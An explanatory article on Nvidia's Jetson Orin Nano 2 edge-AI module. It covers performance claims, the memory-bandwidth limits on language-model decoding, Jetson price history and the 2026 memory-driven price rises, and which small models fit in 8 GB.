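# Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano 2: an entry-level computer for robots and edge AI

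## What Nvidia announced, and how such a computer is measured

On 25 August 2026, the American chip company Nvidia announced the Jetson Orin Nano 2, a small computer for running AI models inside robots, delivery and inspection drones, and camera systems. It is an entry-level model in Jetson, the company's range of computers for such machines. Nvidia (2026) claims that it has twice the inference (running a trained model to get an output) performance of its predecessor, the Jetson Orin Nano Super, in the same physical format. The company also claims that, in its 15-watt mode, it matches the predecessor's performance using 40% less power.

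The Jetson Orin Nano 2 is not yet on sale, and Nvidia expects it to be available in the first half of 2027. Reports of a "release" in August are therefore wrong. *Nvidia doubles compute for entry-level edge robotics with Jetson Orin Nano 2* (Dotson, 2026) opens by saying that Nvidia "announced the release" of the computer, but ends by correctly giving general availability as the first half of 2027. The announcement gives no price, as ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Announces Jetson Orin Nano 2* also notes, and the August performance figures all come from Nvidia.

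### Module, carrier board and developer kit

Nvidia plans to sell the computer in two forms. The module is a small board that holds the processor, graphics processor and memory, and manufacturers build it into finished products. It needs a larger carrier board, which supplies power and the connectors for cameras, networks and everything else. A drone maker either designs a carrier board to fit its airframe or buys one from a specialist.

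A developer kit is a module with a carrier board, for prototyping. According to Nvidia's *Jetson FAQ*, the module inside a kit does not meet the production specification, the kit's warranty lasts one year while a module's normally lasts three, and customers should not put kits into products. Production modules come without software, and customers load what they have developed on the kit. Jetson AI Lab's *Introduction to Jetson* also describes the normal route as starting on a kit, then moving to a production module with a carrier board and enclosure for the product.

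*Jetson Orin Nano 2 doubles inference performance for robotics on the edge* (Demaitre, 2026) reports that Nvidia designed the new module as a drop-in replacement for existing Orin customers. The unchanged physical format matters commercially because a company with a working carrier board could in principle keep it, though a power supply and heat sink sized for the old module may be inadequate for the new one at full power.

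### Why the model runs on board

Edge AI means running AI models on the device that uses the result instead of in a data center. A robot that relied on a data center would have to send its camera images over a network and wait for an answer, and for a moving machine that delay is the most obvious problem. In *As Open Models Spark AI Boom, NVIDIA Jetson Brings It to Life*, Su describes a controller for humanoid robots that runs 50 times a second, with a motion planner that needs about 12 milliseconds per pass on a Jetson Orin. At 50 updates a second, there are 20 milliseconds for each update, and a round trip over a mobile network can easily take that long.

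Connections also fail, and StorageReview's *NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano 2* lists operation with a weak signal, or none, among the reasons for on-board computing. A delivery drone that loses its link, for example, still has to avoid obstacles. In a home, privacy is more likely to be the concern, since a cleaning robot films the inside of people's houses. Nvidia's beginner's guide to edge AI notes that camera feeds processed locally never leave the device.

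Su also cites running cost, because cloud bills grow with every query. A module costs the same however many questions it answers, so it saves money for a robot that interprets video all day, but the saving is doubtful for one that someone talks to twice a week.

A robot's power supply, cooling and weight also limit which computer it can carry. Nvidia's Jetson AGX Thor developer kit has 128 GB of memory but can draw up to 130 watts, according to Nvidia's product page. On a small drone, the battery has to supply every watt and the airframe has to shed it as heat, often through a heat sink that adds weight.

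Developers manage this trade-off with power modes, which cap the module's power draw and therefore its speed. According to Nvidia's guide to power optimization, each mode keeps the module within a power budget by enabling a set number of processor cores at set clock frequencies. The Orin Nano Super has 15-watt and 25-watt modes and an uncapped mode, in which the module slows down if it exceeds its thermal limit. Any performance figure for a Jetson applies to a particular mode. ServeTheHome reports that the new module's two headline claims come from different modes, with the power saving based on a 15-watt mode and the doubled performance on a 40-watt mode.

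### What TOPS counts

A Jetson's performance is usually quoted in TOPS, trillions of operations per second, and Nvidia gives 78 for the new module. This is a theoretical peak, the number of multiplications and additions the chip could do each second if every arithmetic unit were busy on every clock cycle. On these modules the figure comes from the Tensor Cores, the parts of an Nvidia graphics processor that multiply matrices, which is most of the computation in running a neural network.

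For the predecessor, Nvidia's specifications under the JetPack 6.2 software list 32 Tensor Cores running at 1.02 billion ticks per second and a peak of 33 TOPS, which works out at roughly 1,000 operations per core per tick. Yet Nvidia sells the same module as a 67 TOPS computer.

Sparsity explains the gap. A model consists mostly of weights, the numbers it learned in training. If a developer sets two out of every four neighboring weights to zero, the Tensor Cores can skip the zeros, and the quoted peak doubles. A model not prepared this way doesn't benefit. ServeTheHome lists the new module's 78 TOPS as a sparse figure too, so the peak for an ordinary model should be about half that.

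Peak speed also depends on the number format. These TOPS figures are for INT8, or 8-bit integers, which can take only 256 values. For 16-bit numbers, which many language models use, the Orin Nano Super's peak is 17 trillion operations per second, compared with 67 or 33 trillion for INT8, depending on how operations are counted.

None of these numbers includes memory. Memory bandwidth is how many gigabytes can move between the memory and the processor each second, and the limit on the Orin Nano Super is 102. Developers can't raise that limit, but they can reduce the amount of data that has to move. Quantization stores a model's weights in fewer bits, commonly 4 instead of 16, and Nvidia's *Unlock Faster, Smarter Edge Models with 7x Gen AI Performance* compares it to writing a number with fewer decimal places. A model with 8 billion weights takes 16 GB at 16 bits and about 4 GB at 4 bits, so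 the smaller version moves through the same connection in a quarter of the time. Quantization reduces accuracy, usually only slightly, and Nvidia advises developers to test the quantized model on their own task before they rely on it.

### Prefill and decode

The doubling that Nvidia claims is in tokens per second, not TOPS, according to Electronic Design's *Mini SOM Brings LLMs to Robots and Drones*. A token is the unit of text, often part of a word, that a language model reads and writes. The same measure applies to vision language models, which take images or video as well as text and answer in text.

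Such a model works in two phases that strain different parts of the computer. In prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once. In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, with each token depending on the ones before. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, attribute the difference to how much the processor reuses each weight it fetches from memory. During prefill, it applies the weight to every token of the prompt, so it does a lot of arithmetic for each byte fetched. During decode, it uses the weight for only one token and has to fetch it again for the next.

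*RooflineBench* (Bi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the time needed for arithmetic with the time needed to read the model's weights from memory. Each token needs about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, so the arithmetic time is twice the number of weights divided by the processor's peak speed. The reading time is the size of the weights in bytes divided by the memory bandwidth. The longer of the two times limits how fast the computer can process tokens.

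A model with 4 billion weights at 4 bits each takes up 2 GB. On a computer with a memory bandwidth of 100 GB/s and the Orin Nano Super's 17 trillion 16-bit operations per second, the 8 billion operations needed to write one token take about half a millisecond, but reading the weights takes 20 milliseconds. The arithmetic units are idle more than 95% of the time, so doubling their speed would not produce tokens any faster.

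With a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the same model still takes 20 milliseconds to read its weights once, but the arithmetic takes nearly half a second, a thousand times as long as for one token. A processor twice as fast would then roughly halve the wait. In theory, arithmetic starts to take longer than reading the weights at a little over 40 tokens. *EdgeReasoning* (2025) measured the same pattern on a Jetson Orin with models of 1.5 to 14 billion weights, finding that bandwidth limits prefill for short prompts and arithmetic limits it for longer ones. This matters for robots because a single camera image can enter a vision language model as hundreds of tokens. A robot that looks at a scene and answers in three words therefore spends much of its time in prefill, but with long answers most of that time shifts to decode.

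*metalSPARSE* (2026), a study on Apple's graphics processors, concludes that sparsity, which skips half the weights, speeds up decode only because there are fewer bytes to read. The extra arithmetic speed that doubles the advertised TOPS does not make decode faster. The saving in bytes is less than half because the computer also has to store which weights were kept, so a sparse 16-bit model takes up 56% of its original size.

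### The bandwidth rule

For decode, all this reduces to one division. For one user, with the model writing one token at a time:

most tokens per second ≈ memory bandwidth (GB/s) ÷ weights read per token (GB)

With 100 GB/s of memory bandwidth and 2 GB of weights, the ceiling is 50 tokens per second. The formula leaves out TOPS because it assumes the processor is fast enough to keep up with the memory, which is true of the Orin generation but not of every small computer. On the much weaker Nano, *LazyWeights* (2026) found that arithmetic limited the speed and that reading fewer bytes saved little time.

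The words "read per token" matter because some models use only some of their weights for each token. Mixtral 8×7B, a "mixture of experts" model, has 46.7 billion weights and uses 12.9 billion of them per token, according to Patel and Singh. It decodes at the speed of a model with 12.9 billion weights, but the memory has to hold all 46.7 billion.

Real systems run below the ceiling, some far below. In Nvidia's JetPack 6.2 benchmarks, the Orin Nano Super ran Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B at 4 bits and generated 19.1 tokens per second, 75% of the ceiling of about 25 (102 divided by 4). The far smaller SmolLM2 1.7B reached 64.5 tokens per second, 54% of its ceiling of 120.

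Part of the loss comes from software that does not keep the memory busy. On the Orin Nano Super, the programs that *LazyWeights* tested used 40 to 64% of the available bandwidth. *An MLIR-Based Compilation Method for Large Language Models* (2026) reached 78 to 83% on a different edge chip with 64 GB/s, using code compiled specially for that chip. Its figures also follow the rule closely, since a model 3.2 times as large ran 3.0 times as slowly. At 40 to 83% of the bandwidth, the 50 tokens per second in the example would fall to between 20 and about 41. *RUBATO* (2026) gives 75% of the bandwidth as a practical estimate for common graphics processors.

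Each token also involves fixed delays, such as the time it takes to start each small program on the graphics processor. These delays take up a larger share of the total time when the model is small and can be read quickly, which probably explains SmolLM2's poor result. They can't be the only reason models fall short of their ceilings, because Gemma 2 9B, the largest model in Nvidia's list for this module, reached only 9.2 tokens per second, about 40% of its ceiling.

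A longer conversation gives the model more data to read for each new token. The model stores intermediate results for all earlier tokens in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recalculate them, but it must read this cache at every step. Patel and Singh calculate that for a Llama model with 8 billion weights, the cache takes 0.5 GB at about 4,000 tokens. That adds 13% to the 4 GB of weights the model must read. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measured how far speed can fall as the text grows, though on a data-center processor, Nvidia's A100. With Llama 3.1 8B and 2,048 tokens of context, a step took 19.3 milliseconds, compared with a minimum of 8 set by memory bandwidth. At 16,384 tokens, it took 41.5 milliseconds, compared with a minimum of 9. The extra reading accounts for only about 1 of the additional 22 milliseconds, so most of the slowdown had a cause other than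 memory bandwidth.

A system can also exceed the speed the rule predicts by generating more than one token each time it reads the weights. Serving several users at once does this, but a model on a robot usually serves only that robot. Speculative decoding is more useful there. A small, fast model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. Nvidia measured 16.2 tokens per second with this method and 6.3 without it on Jetson Thor, using a 70-billion-weight Llama model and a single user. The gain depends on how often the small model predicts correctly, and that model needs its own memory, which is scarce on an 8 GB module.

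## 2019 to July 2026: from the first Jetson Nano to the price rises

Nvidia's entry-level Jetson line began in 2019 with a $99 kit for hobbyists. The Jetson Orin Nano followed in 2023 at five times the price. In December 2024, a software update turned the same hardware into the faster Orin Nano Super, and Nvidia halved the price. In July 2026, the company raised the price by 60%.

| Developer kit | Jetson Nano | Orin Nano | Orin Nano Super |
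|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | March 2019 | March 2023 | December 2024 |
| Launch price | $99 | $499 | $249 |
| Memory | 4 GB | 8 GB | 8 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 25.6 GB/s | 68 GB/s | 102 GB/s |
| Peak speed | 0.47 trillion 16-bit operations per second | 40 TOPS | 67 TOPS |
| Highest fixed power mode | 10 W | 15 W | 25 W |

### The Jetson Nano

Nvidia (2019) announced the Jetson Nano on 18 March 2019. The developer kit went on sale that day, and production modules followed in June at $129 each for orders of 1,000 or more. Nvidia still quotes its module prices for orders of that size, so a small robotics company can expect to pay more.

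The graphics processor had 128 CUDA cores, the general-purpose arithmetic units in Nvidia's chips, but no Tensor Cores. Nvidia expected companies to build network video recorders, home robots and gateways around the module. Nvidia also published plans for hobbyists to build JetBot, a small robot made from off-the-shelf parts.

By the bandwidth rule, a language model with 2 GB of weights could generate at most about 13 tokens per second on this computer (25.6 GB/s divided by 2 GB). The actual speed would be lower because, as *LazyWeights* found, the Nano's processor can't process data as fast as its memory supplies it.

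Nvidia (2020) cut the module's price to $99 from 1 September 2020. The kit went the other way and cost $149 by 2023.

### The Orin Nano and the claim of 80 times the performance

Nvidia (2022) announced two Orin Nano modules in September 2022, for delivery from January 2023. The 4 GB version peaked at 20 TOPS and cost $199, and the 8 GB version peaked at 40 TOPS and cost $299. The $499 developer kit, which contains the 8 GB module, began shipping in April 2023, according to Nvidia's *Develop AI-Powered Robots, Smart Vision Systems, and More*.

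Nvidia advertised 80 times the performance of the Jetson Nano. Halfacree (2023), in *Jetson Gets a Rocket Boost*, called this technically true "but with a big caveat". Nvidia had counted 16-bit operations on the old computer and 8-bit operations on the new one. The new computer's 40 TOPS also assumes sparsity, while the old one's figure does not. For 16-bit operations without sparsity, Nvidia's specifications give 10 trillion per second on the new computer and 0.47 trillion on the old one, a gain of about 21 times. For 32-bit operations, the gain is 5.4 times.

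The gains on real vision models lay between these extremes. PeopleNet, which detects people in video, went from 2 frames per second to 116, and a model that recognizes actions went from 32 to 368. Halfacree puts the range at 12 to 59 times, with part of the gain coming from faster hardware and part from the switch to 8-bit numbers. The older computer was too slow to run some of these models usefully on live video, and the newer one was fast enough.

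The Orin Nano lacks the hardware video encoder that the Jetson Nano had. The Jetson Nano could compress eight streams of 1080p video at once, while the Orin Nano has to compress video on its main processor and can handle three at most. This matters for camera systems that record or transmit video, because compression leaves less processor time for other work.

Companies with a Jetson Nano product also needed a new carrier board. According to Nvidia, the two generations of module have the same physical format but different pin connections. A manufacturer could design one board for both, using only the connections they share, but couldn't simply swap the modules on an existing board. The Orin Nano shares its pin layout with the Orin NX, the next model up, so a customer who outgrows the Orin Nano can move to the NX on the same board.

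At $499, the kit was no longer an impulse purchase. Halfacree expected many teachers to stay with the much slower Jetson Nano, even though Nvidia offered them the new kit for $399.

### How the Super update sped up existing hardware

In December 2024, Nvidia renamed the existing Orin Nano kit the Orin Nano Super, cut its price from $499 to $249 and released software that lets the module run faster. The hardware did not change, and existing owners could install the update for free.

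The software adds a power mode with higher clock speeds. According to Nvidia, it raises the graphics processor from 635 to 1,020 MHz and the main processor from 1.5 to 1.7 GHz. Peak speed rises from 40 to 67 TOPS because the same 32 Tensor Cores run at a higher clock speed.

The update also raised the memory clock. The memory connection is 128 bits wide, so it moves 16 bytes per transfer. Going from about 4.25 billion to 6.4 billion transfers per second raised the bandwidth from 68 GB/s to 102 GB/s. By the bandwidth rule, this should have helped language models more than any other part of the update.

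The extra speed required more electricity and produced more heat. A chip's power draw rises with its clock speed, and rises more than proportionally if the higher clock also needs a higher voltage. According to Halfacree's *NVIDIA Unveils the Jetson Orin Nano Super* (2024), the old software held the module to a target of 15 watts and the new mode raised the target to 25. Peak speed and power both rose by about two thirds, so peak speed per watt stayed at 2.7 TOPS.

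The update reached production modules shortly afterwards, in JetPack 6.2. It raised the 4 GB module from 20 to 34 TOPS and its memory bandwidth from 34 to 51 GB/s. Manufacturers have to choose a new configuration when they install the software, because the default leaves the faster modes off. Nvidia also told them to check that their product could handle the extra heat. For example, a sealed camera with a heat sink designed for 15 watts gains little from a 25-watt mode.

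### Why some models gained more than others

Nvidia tested language models with 4-bit weights on the developer kit before and after the update. The models date from 2024, so the results are now more useful as a record of the update's effect than as a guide to which models to run.

| Model | Before (tokens per second) | After (tokens per second) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 21.5 | 34.97 | 63% |
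| Llama 3.2 3B | 27.7 | 43.07 | 55% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.2 | 21.75 | 53% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14 | 19.14 | 37% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.2 | 9.21 | 28% |

Memory bandwidth rose by 50%, so a model limited only by bandwidth should have become 50% faster. The graphics processor's clock rose by a little over 60%, so a model limited only by the processor should have sped up by about that much. The speedups for Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B fall between these figures, which suggests that both limits affected them.

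Gemma 2 2B sped up in proportion to the clock. It also runs at less than half the speed that its size and the memory bandwidth would allow, so the processor was probably its main limit. The effect is clearer in vision transformers, which analyze a whole image at once. Their work resembles prefill, and five of the seven that Nvidia tested sped up by 60% to 69%.

The two largest models gained less than either the bandwidth or the clock did, probably because they hit the module's power limit and the module slowed down. Nvidia warns in its benchmark notes that this kind of throttling affects the results.

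A comparison with the 8 GB Orin NX supports this explanation. After the update, that module has the same memory capacity and bandwidth as the Orin Nano Super, but its graphics clock is 15% higher and it has a power mode of up to 40 watts. It was 8 to 12% faster on the five smaller models in Nvidia's tests, 21% faster on Llama 3.1 8B, and 45% faster on Gemma 2 9B. The higher clock and identical memory can't account for a 45% difference, but the larger power budget could. If so, throttling also partly explains why Gemma 2 9B reached only about 40% of its bandwidth ceiling on the Orin Nano Super.

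The update raised the 16 GB Orin NX's graphics clock by 28% but left its memory bandwidth at 102 GB/s, so its results help show how much bandwidth matters. Five of the seven language models gained only 11 to 16%, and Llama 3.1 8B gained the least. It was already running at 80% of the limit set by memory bandwidth, so a faster processor could not help much.

Higher clocks don't fully explain Nvidia's results. InternVL2.5 4B, a vision language model, went from 2.5 to 5.1 tokens per second on the Orin Nano, but no clock on the module doubled. Something else, perhaps the software, must have differed between the two runs.

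The update made Llama 3.1 8B faster but may also have increased the energy it uses per token, which matters for a robot on a battery. Nvidia did not publish the power draw during these tests. If the module used its full 15 watts before the update and 25 watts after, Llama's energy use rose 22%, from 1.07 to 1.31 joules per token, while Gemma 2 2B's stayed at about 0.7 joules.

### The end of the older modules

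The first sign of trouble for Jetson customers in 2026 came in April, when Connect Tech, a Canadian company that builds systems around Jetson modules, told customers that Nvidia was retiring several pre-Orin modules early. According to CNX Software's *NVIDIA phases out several Jetson modules due to high LPDDR4 RAM prices*, the notice covered the TX2 NX, TX2i, AGX Xavier and Xavier NX. All four use LPDDR4, an older generation of low-power memory chip, and Connect Tech attributed the early retirements to that memory's constrained supply and pricing.

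Memory manufacturers have been moving away from LPDDR4. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Discontinues Older Jetson Modules With LPDDR4 Memory* reports that Samsung has stopped making it. Other companies still make it, but demand for their supply remains high.

Connect Tech set 1 July 2026 as the last day for orders and 15 July 2027 as the last day for shipments. Customers could no longer cancel or return new orders. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia accelerates end-of-life for some Jetson AI processors due to memory shortages* cites Connect Tech as saying that Nvidia had applied the no-cancellation rule to every TX2 and Xavier model.

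These dates are much earlier than Nvidia had promised. Its *Jetson FAQ* had listed the AGX Xavier and Xavier NX as available until January 2028, and the industrial version of the AGX Xavier until July 2031. A manufacturer that had relied on that date when designing the industrial module into a machine would get its last delivery from Connect Tech four years early.

However, these dates come from one supplier, Connect Tech, and Nvidia kept Xavier modules on its price list after Connect Tech's ordering deadline. The notice did not include the original Jetson Nano, which also uses LPDDR4. The Nano stayed on sale, and its price soon doubled.

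### The July 2026 price list

In July, Nvidia raised the prices on its website for the whole Jetson range by at least 33%, without an announcement. A reader of the hardware site VideoCardz noticed the change, according to Notebookcheck's *Nvidia quietly increases Jetson prices by up to 101%*, published on 22 July.

The price of the Orin Nano Super developer kit rose from $249 to $399. The 8 GB production module rose from $299 to $399, and the 4 GB module from $199 to $349. The 4 GB module is now a poor bargain for most customers, since another $50 buys twice the memory, bandwidth and peak speed.

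Before July, the kit cost $50 less than the module alone, even though it also included a carrier board, a fan and a power supply. Nvidia had also priced the kit below the module in 2019, when the Jetson Nano kit cost $99 and the module $129. It presumably kept kit prices low to attract developers, who would later need modules for their products. The kit and the module now both cost $399.

Nvidia gave no reason for the increases. Notebookcheck reports that industry observers suspected memory prices, and Nvidia's actions and statements this year support that explanation. In February, Nvidia raised the price of DGX Spark, a desktop computer for AI, from $3,999 to $4,699, citing "worldwide constraints in memory supply" in its *2/23/2026 Price Change Announcement* (2026). A statement from July is better evidence because it concerns Jetson. When Nvidia announced a new module with 32 GB of memory,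 it wrote that moving to it "helps reduce costs amid high memory prices".

The shortage also affected much larger customers. Ford and King (2026), in *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%*, reported in August that many servers containing Nvidia's AI chips would cost over 15% more from early 2027. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the world's DRAM, the memory used in both servers and Jetson modules, and they have not kept up with demand from AI data centers. Outlook Respawn's *Nvidia Reportedly Raises GPU Bundle Prices by Up to 30%* (2026) mentions a reported 20% increase in Samsung's DRAM prices for the third quarter.

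The price list itself offers another test. If memory was the cause, modules with more of it should have gone up by more dollars. Dividing each increase by the module's memory gives the following:

| Module | Memory | Old price | New price | Increase per GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Nano | 4 GB | $99 | $199 | $25.00 |
| Xavier NX | 8 GB | $399 | $599 | $25.00 |
| Xavier NX | 16 GB | $499 | $899 | $25.00 |
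| Orin Nano | 4 GB | $199 | $349 | $37.50 |
| Orin Nano | 8 GB | $299 | $399 | $12.50 |
| Orin NX | 8 GB | $399 | $649 | $31.25 |
| Orin NX | 16 GB | $599 | $999 | $25.00 |
| AGX Orin | 32 GB | $899 | $1,799 | $28.13 |
| AGX Orin | 64 GB | $1,599 | $2,999 | $21.88 |
| Thor T4000 | 64 GB | $1,999 | $2,999 | $15.63 |
| Thor T5000 | 128 GB | $2,999 | $4,999 | $15.63 |

The Jetson Nano and both Xavier NX modules, which use LPDDR4, rose in price by exactly $25 per gigabyte of memory. The two Thor modules, from Nvidia's newest generation, also rose by the same amount per gigabyte as each other. Nvidia therefore probably considered memory when it set these prices.

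Memory costs can't explain the differences between the Orin Nano price rises. The 4 GB module went up by $150 and the 8 GB module by only $100, while the developer kit, which also has 8 GB, went up by $150. Nvidia must have had other reasons for spreading the increase this way. It may have wanted to limit the rise for its most useful small module, or to stop selling kits so cheaply.

Nvidia also chose to pass the cost on. Ford and King put its gross margin, the share of sales left after production costs, at 75%. They take the server price rises as a sign of how much power memory makers have gained, since even Nvidia could not absorb the cost. But that margin comes largely from data-center chips, and a $299 module with 8 GB of memory probably earned much less.

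The old kit price is still easy to find online. Nvidia's *What Are the Best Compute Modules for AI Products* (2026), last updated on 11 May, gives $249, and any article from August or later that quotes this as the current price is out of date. JetsonHacks' *August 2026 Newsletter* (2026), published the day after Nvidia announced the Orin Nano 2, confirms the new price of $399 and notes that this is still $100 less than the kit cost in 2023. The price appears not to have changed again by early December, although Nvidia did not announce the July change.

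### The range in July 2026

Orin modules made up the lower half of the Jetson range in July, and Thor modules the upper half. An 8 GB Orin Nano cost $399, while the cheapest Thor module on sale, the T4000, cost $2,999. At the new prices, the T4000 cost the same as the older 64 GB AGX Orin, and JetsonHacks saw little reason to choose the AGX Orin unless an existing product required it.

Nvidia announced two smaller Thor modules that month, the T3000 with 32 GB of memory and the T2000 with 16 GB, and expects both in the first quarter of 2027. Nvidia had not yet given prices when ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Announces Expanded Jetson Thor Lineup with Mid-Range T3000 and T2000 Modules* was published, but the article predicts they will be lower than the T4000's.

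The T3000 has the same 273 GB/s of memory bandwidth as the larger Thor modules. Nvidia claims its inference performance is similar to the T5000's, though the T5000 has four times the memory and more than twice the peak speed. The claim is plausible for generating text, where speed depends mainly on memory bandwidth, as long as the model fits in 32 GB. Prefill should still take longer on the T3000.

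The T2000 is closer to the entry level. Its bandwidth of 137 GB/s limits a model with 2 GB of weights to about 68 tokens per second, only a third more than the Orin Nano Super's 51. Its main advantages are twice the memory and much faster arithmetic, with a peak of 400 trillion operations per second (TOPS). That peak is for 4-bit numbers with sparsity, so it isn't directly comparable with the Orin Nano Super's 67 TOPS, which is for 8-bit numbers.

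Alongside the new modules, Nvidia released what it calls agent skills, instructions that help AI agents reduce the memory a developer's software uses. Nvidia said the purpose was to let customers buy modules with less memory. It gave the example of the robot makers UBTech and Agile Robots, which cut memory use by up to 15 GB and moved from the 64 GB AGX Orin to the 32 GB version. That move saved $700 per module at the old prices and saves $1,200 at the new ones. SandStar, which makes systems for shops, moved from a 16 GB Orin NX to an 8 GB one, which now saves $350 instead of $200. Customers using the 8 GB Orin Nano have less to gain, because the only module with less memory is just $50 cheaper.

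Nvidia counted a million Jetson developers in September 2022. In July 2026 its vice president of robotics, Deepu Talla, said there were more than two and a half million, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia unveils Jetson Thor computers for mainstream robotics and edge AI*. He also said that over 10,000 companies had launched products based on Jetson or were developing them.

Those companies can care as much about how long Nvidia will keep making a module as about its price, since a delivery robot or factory camera may stay in production for many years. In *Product Lifecycle Extension of Jetson Xavier NX and Jetson Orin family*, Nvidia promises to keep the commercial Orin modules, including the Orin Nano, available until the first quarter of 2032, two years longer than originally planned. Nvidia also extended the 16 GB Xavier NX to early 2028, and Connect Tech's last shipments of that module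 are due in July 2027.

Orin modules are safer from the shortage that led to the Xavier being discontinued early, because they use newer LPDDR5 memory. Even so, a manufacturer planning to build a product around the Orin Nano into the 2030s would be wise to treat Nvidia's commitment to supply it until 2032 as an intention rather than a guarantee, and to set aside enough money for a large final order. Nvidia makes no such commitment for developer kits, and several were out of stock in the United States when prices rose.

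## 2025 and 2026: AI models small enough for 8 GB of memory

The Orin Nano Super and the Orin Nano 2 both have 8 GB of memory, enough for a language model with up to about 10 billion parameters if each is stored in 4 bits. Models of that size improved greatly in 2025 and 2026, and Nvidia presented the new computer as a way to use them. At the launch, its head of robotics, Deepu Talla, said that small and medium models had "reached the accuracy of last year's largest frontier models", meaning the most capable models of 2025.

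Published scores roughly support him for models with about 30 billion parameters, which don't fit in 8 GB. The models that do fit are well behind the best of 2025, although they beat some much larger models from early that year.

### What fits

The memory a model's weights take up is easy to calculate:

weights (GB) = parameters (billions) × bits per weight ÷ 8

On a Jetson, the main processor and the graphics processor use the same memory, so the model has to share it with the operating system and other programs. According to Nvidia's *Maximizing Memory Efficiency to Run Bigger Models on NVIDIA Jetson* (2026), about 7.6 of the 8 GB is usable. Linux without a graphical desktop takes 1.1 GB of that, which leaves about 6.5 GB.

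| Parameters | Weights at 16 bits | Weights at 4 bits | Left over from 6.5 GB at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 4 GB | 1 GB | 5.5 GB |
| 4 billion | 8 GB | 2 GB | 4.5 GB |
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB | 2.5 GB |
| 30 billion | 60 GB | 15 GB | 8.5 GB short |

Without quantization, even a 4-billion-parameter model would not fit.

The leftover memory has to hold the inference software, the camera pipeline and the key-value cache. 4-bit models also take up more memory than the formula predicts, because developers usually keep some parts at higher precision. When Nvidia quantized Alibaba's Qwen3 8B from 16 bits to 4, it saved about 10 GB instead of the predicted 12 GB.

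Enerzai, a company that compresses models, ran Llama 3.1 8B at 4 bits on a Jetson Orin Nano. Its *Running 8B Llama on Jetson Orin Nano* reports a peak of 5.2 GB of graphics memory and 6.8 GB in total, which leaves only 0.8 GB for the rest of a robot's software.

Long conversations need more memory because the cache grows with each token. The University of Virginia's *Gemma 3 Memory Requirements* lists 2.4 GB of weights for the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 at 4 bits. The cache adds 0.4 GB at 4,000 tokens, 2.9 GB at 32,000 and 11.6 GB at 128,000. A model specified for 128,000 tokens may therefore run out of memory on an 8 GB Jetson long before it reaches that limit.

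Nvidia says the practical limits are about 10 billion parameters for language models and 4 billion for vision language models. A guide on its developer forum, *AI Models That Run on Jetson Orin Nano Super (8GB)*, gives more cautious estimates for robots that also listen and speak. It estimates that a model with 3 to 4 billion parameters needs 3 to 4 GB, which leaves room for speech recognition and a synthetic voice. A model with 7 or 8 billion needs 5 to 6 GB, so the system has to move some data to a solid-state drive, which is far slower than memory.

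A model's name can understate its size. Google's Gemma 4 E4B has 4.5 billion "effective" parameters but 8 billion in total, according to Google DeepMind. The difference is mostly large lookup tables, which need little arithmetic but still have to be stored. Unsloth, which publishes compressed versions of open models, recommends 5.5 to 6 GB of memory for E4B at 4 bits, and 4 GB for the smaller E2B.

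### Talla's range of 5 to 30 billion parameters

Talla said that compact frontier models usually have 5 to 30 billion parameters, Electronic Design reports. Only the lower end of that range fits in the Orin Nano 2's 8 GB of memory. At 4 bits per weight, a model with 30 billion parameters needs 15 GB for its weights alone.

Fitting those weights into 6.5 GB would mean storing each one in about 1.7 bits, with no room left for anything else. Enerzai compressed its 8-billion-parameter Llama model even further, to 1.58 bits per weight, and cut total memory use from 6.8 to 4.1 GB. But in its post, Enerzai gives no accuracy scores and says the compressed model needs more training to follow instructions well.

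A mixture-of-experts model doesn't solve the problem either, since all its weights have to be in memory. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning uses only 3.6 billion parameters per token, but its full 31.6 billion take up about 16 GB at 4 bits each.

Talla may have been describing a class of models rather than what the Orin Nano 2 can run. Su gives a similar range, 2 to 30 billion parameters, for Jetson developer kits in general. Nvidia's *Frontier Reasoning Reaches the Edge*, published ten days after the launch, recommends Gemma 4 E4B for the Orin Nano. Its examples of models with 27 and 30 billion parameters are for the much larger AGX Orin and AGX Thor. Electronic Design says that the Orin Nano 2 can run models with "tens of billions of parameters", but models that large don't fit in 8 GB at 4 bits per parameter.

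### How software frees memory

Turning off the graphical desktop, which a drone or factory camera doesn't need, saves the most memory in the operating system. Nvidia says this frees up to 865 MB. If the product has no display or camera, developers can reclaim about 100 MB more from memory reserved for them. In a video pipeline, removing the display stages, switching from Python to C++ and running outside a container can save up to 412 MB.

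The choice of inference program matters more than all of these. Nvidia measured its savings with llama.cpp, a lightweight C++ program, and warns that a heavier framework can add over 2.7 GB before it loads any weights. That is more memory than the 4-bit weights of a 4-billion-parameter model take up.

JetPack 7.2, the version of Nvidia's Jetson system software released on 1 June 2026, makes such savings easier to get. It includes the agent skills described earlier and adds official support for Yocto, a set of tools for building a Linux system with only what a product needs. Nvidia's *Deploy Agentic-Ready AI at the Edge with Memory Efficiency* gives no figure for how much memory JetPack 7.2 saves on an Orin Nano, and the amount will depend on how much software a developer had already removed by hand.

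A user replying to the forum guide criticized Nvidia's choice of Ubuntu, the standard Linux version on Jetson, for its many background services, and reported cutting its memory use to about 256 MB. Nvidia reports that two customers also cut their memory use: SandStar, the retail company that moved from a 16 GB module to an 8 GB one, by nearly 40%, and NoTraffic, which makes traffic-signal systems, by 29%.

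Nvidia's best demonstration is an assistant for Reachy Mini, a small conversational robot. On an 8 GB Orin Nano, the assistant runs a vision language model, speech recognition, a synthetic voice, the robot's control software and a web dashboard together in 4.5 GB of memory. Running the vision language model at 4 bits instead of 16 reduces its memory use from 6.6 GB to 2.2 GB.

### Cosmos Reason2-2B on the Orin Nano Super

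The vision language model in that assistant is Cosmos Reason2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters that Nvidia made for robots and video analysis. When developers first tried to run it on small Jetsons, Nvidia's stated minimum was 24 GB of graphics memory, according to Embedl's *Cosmos-Reason2-2B running on Jetson Orin Nano Super 8GB*.

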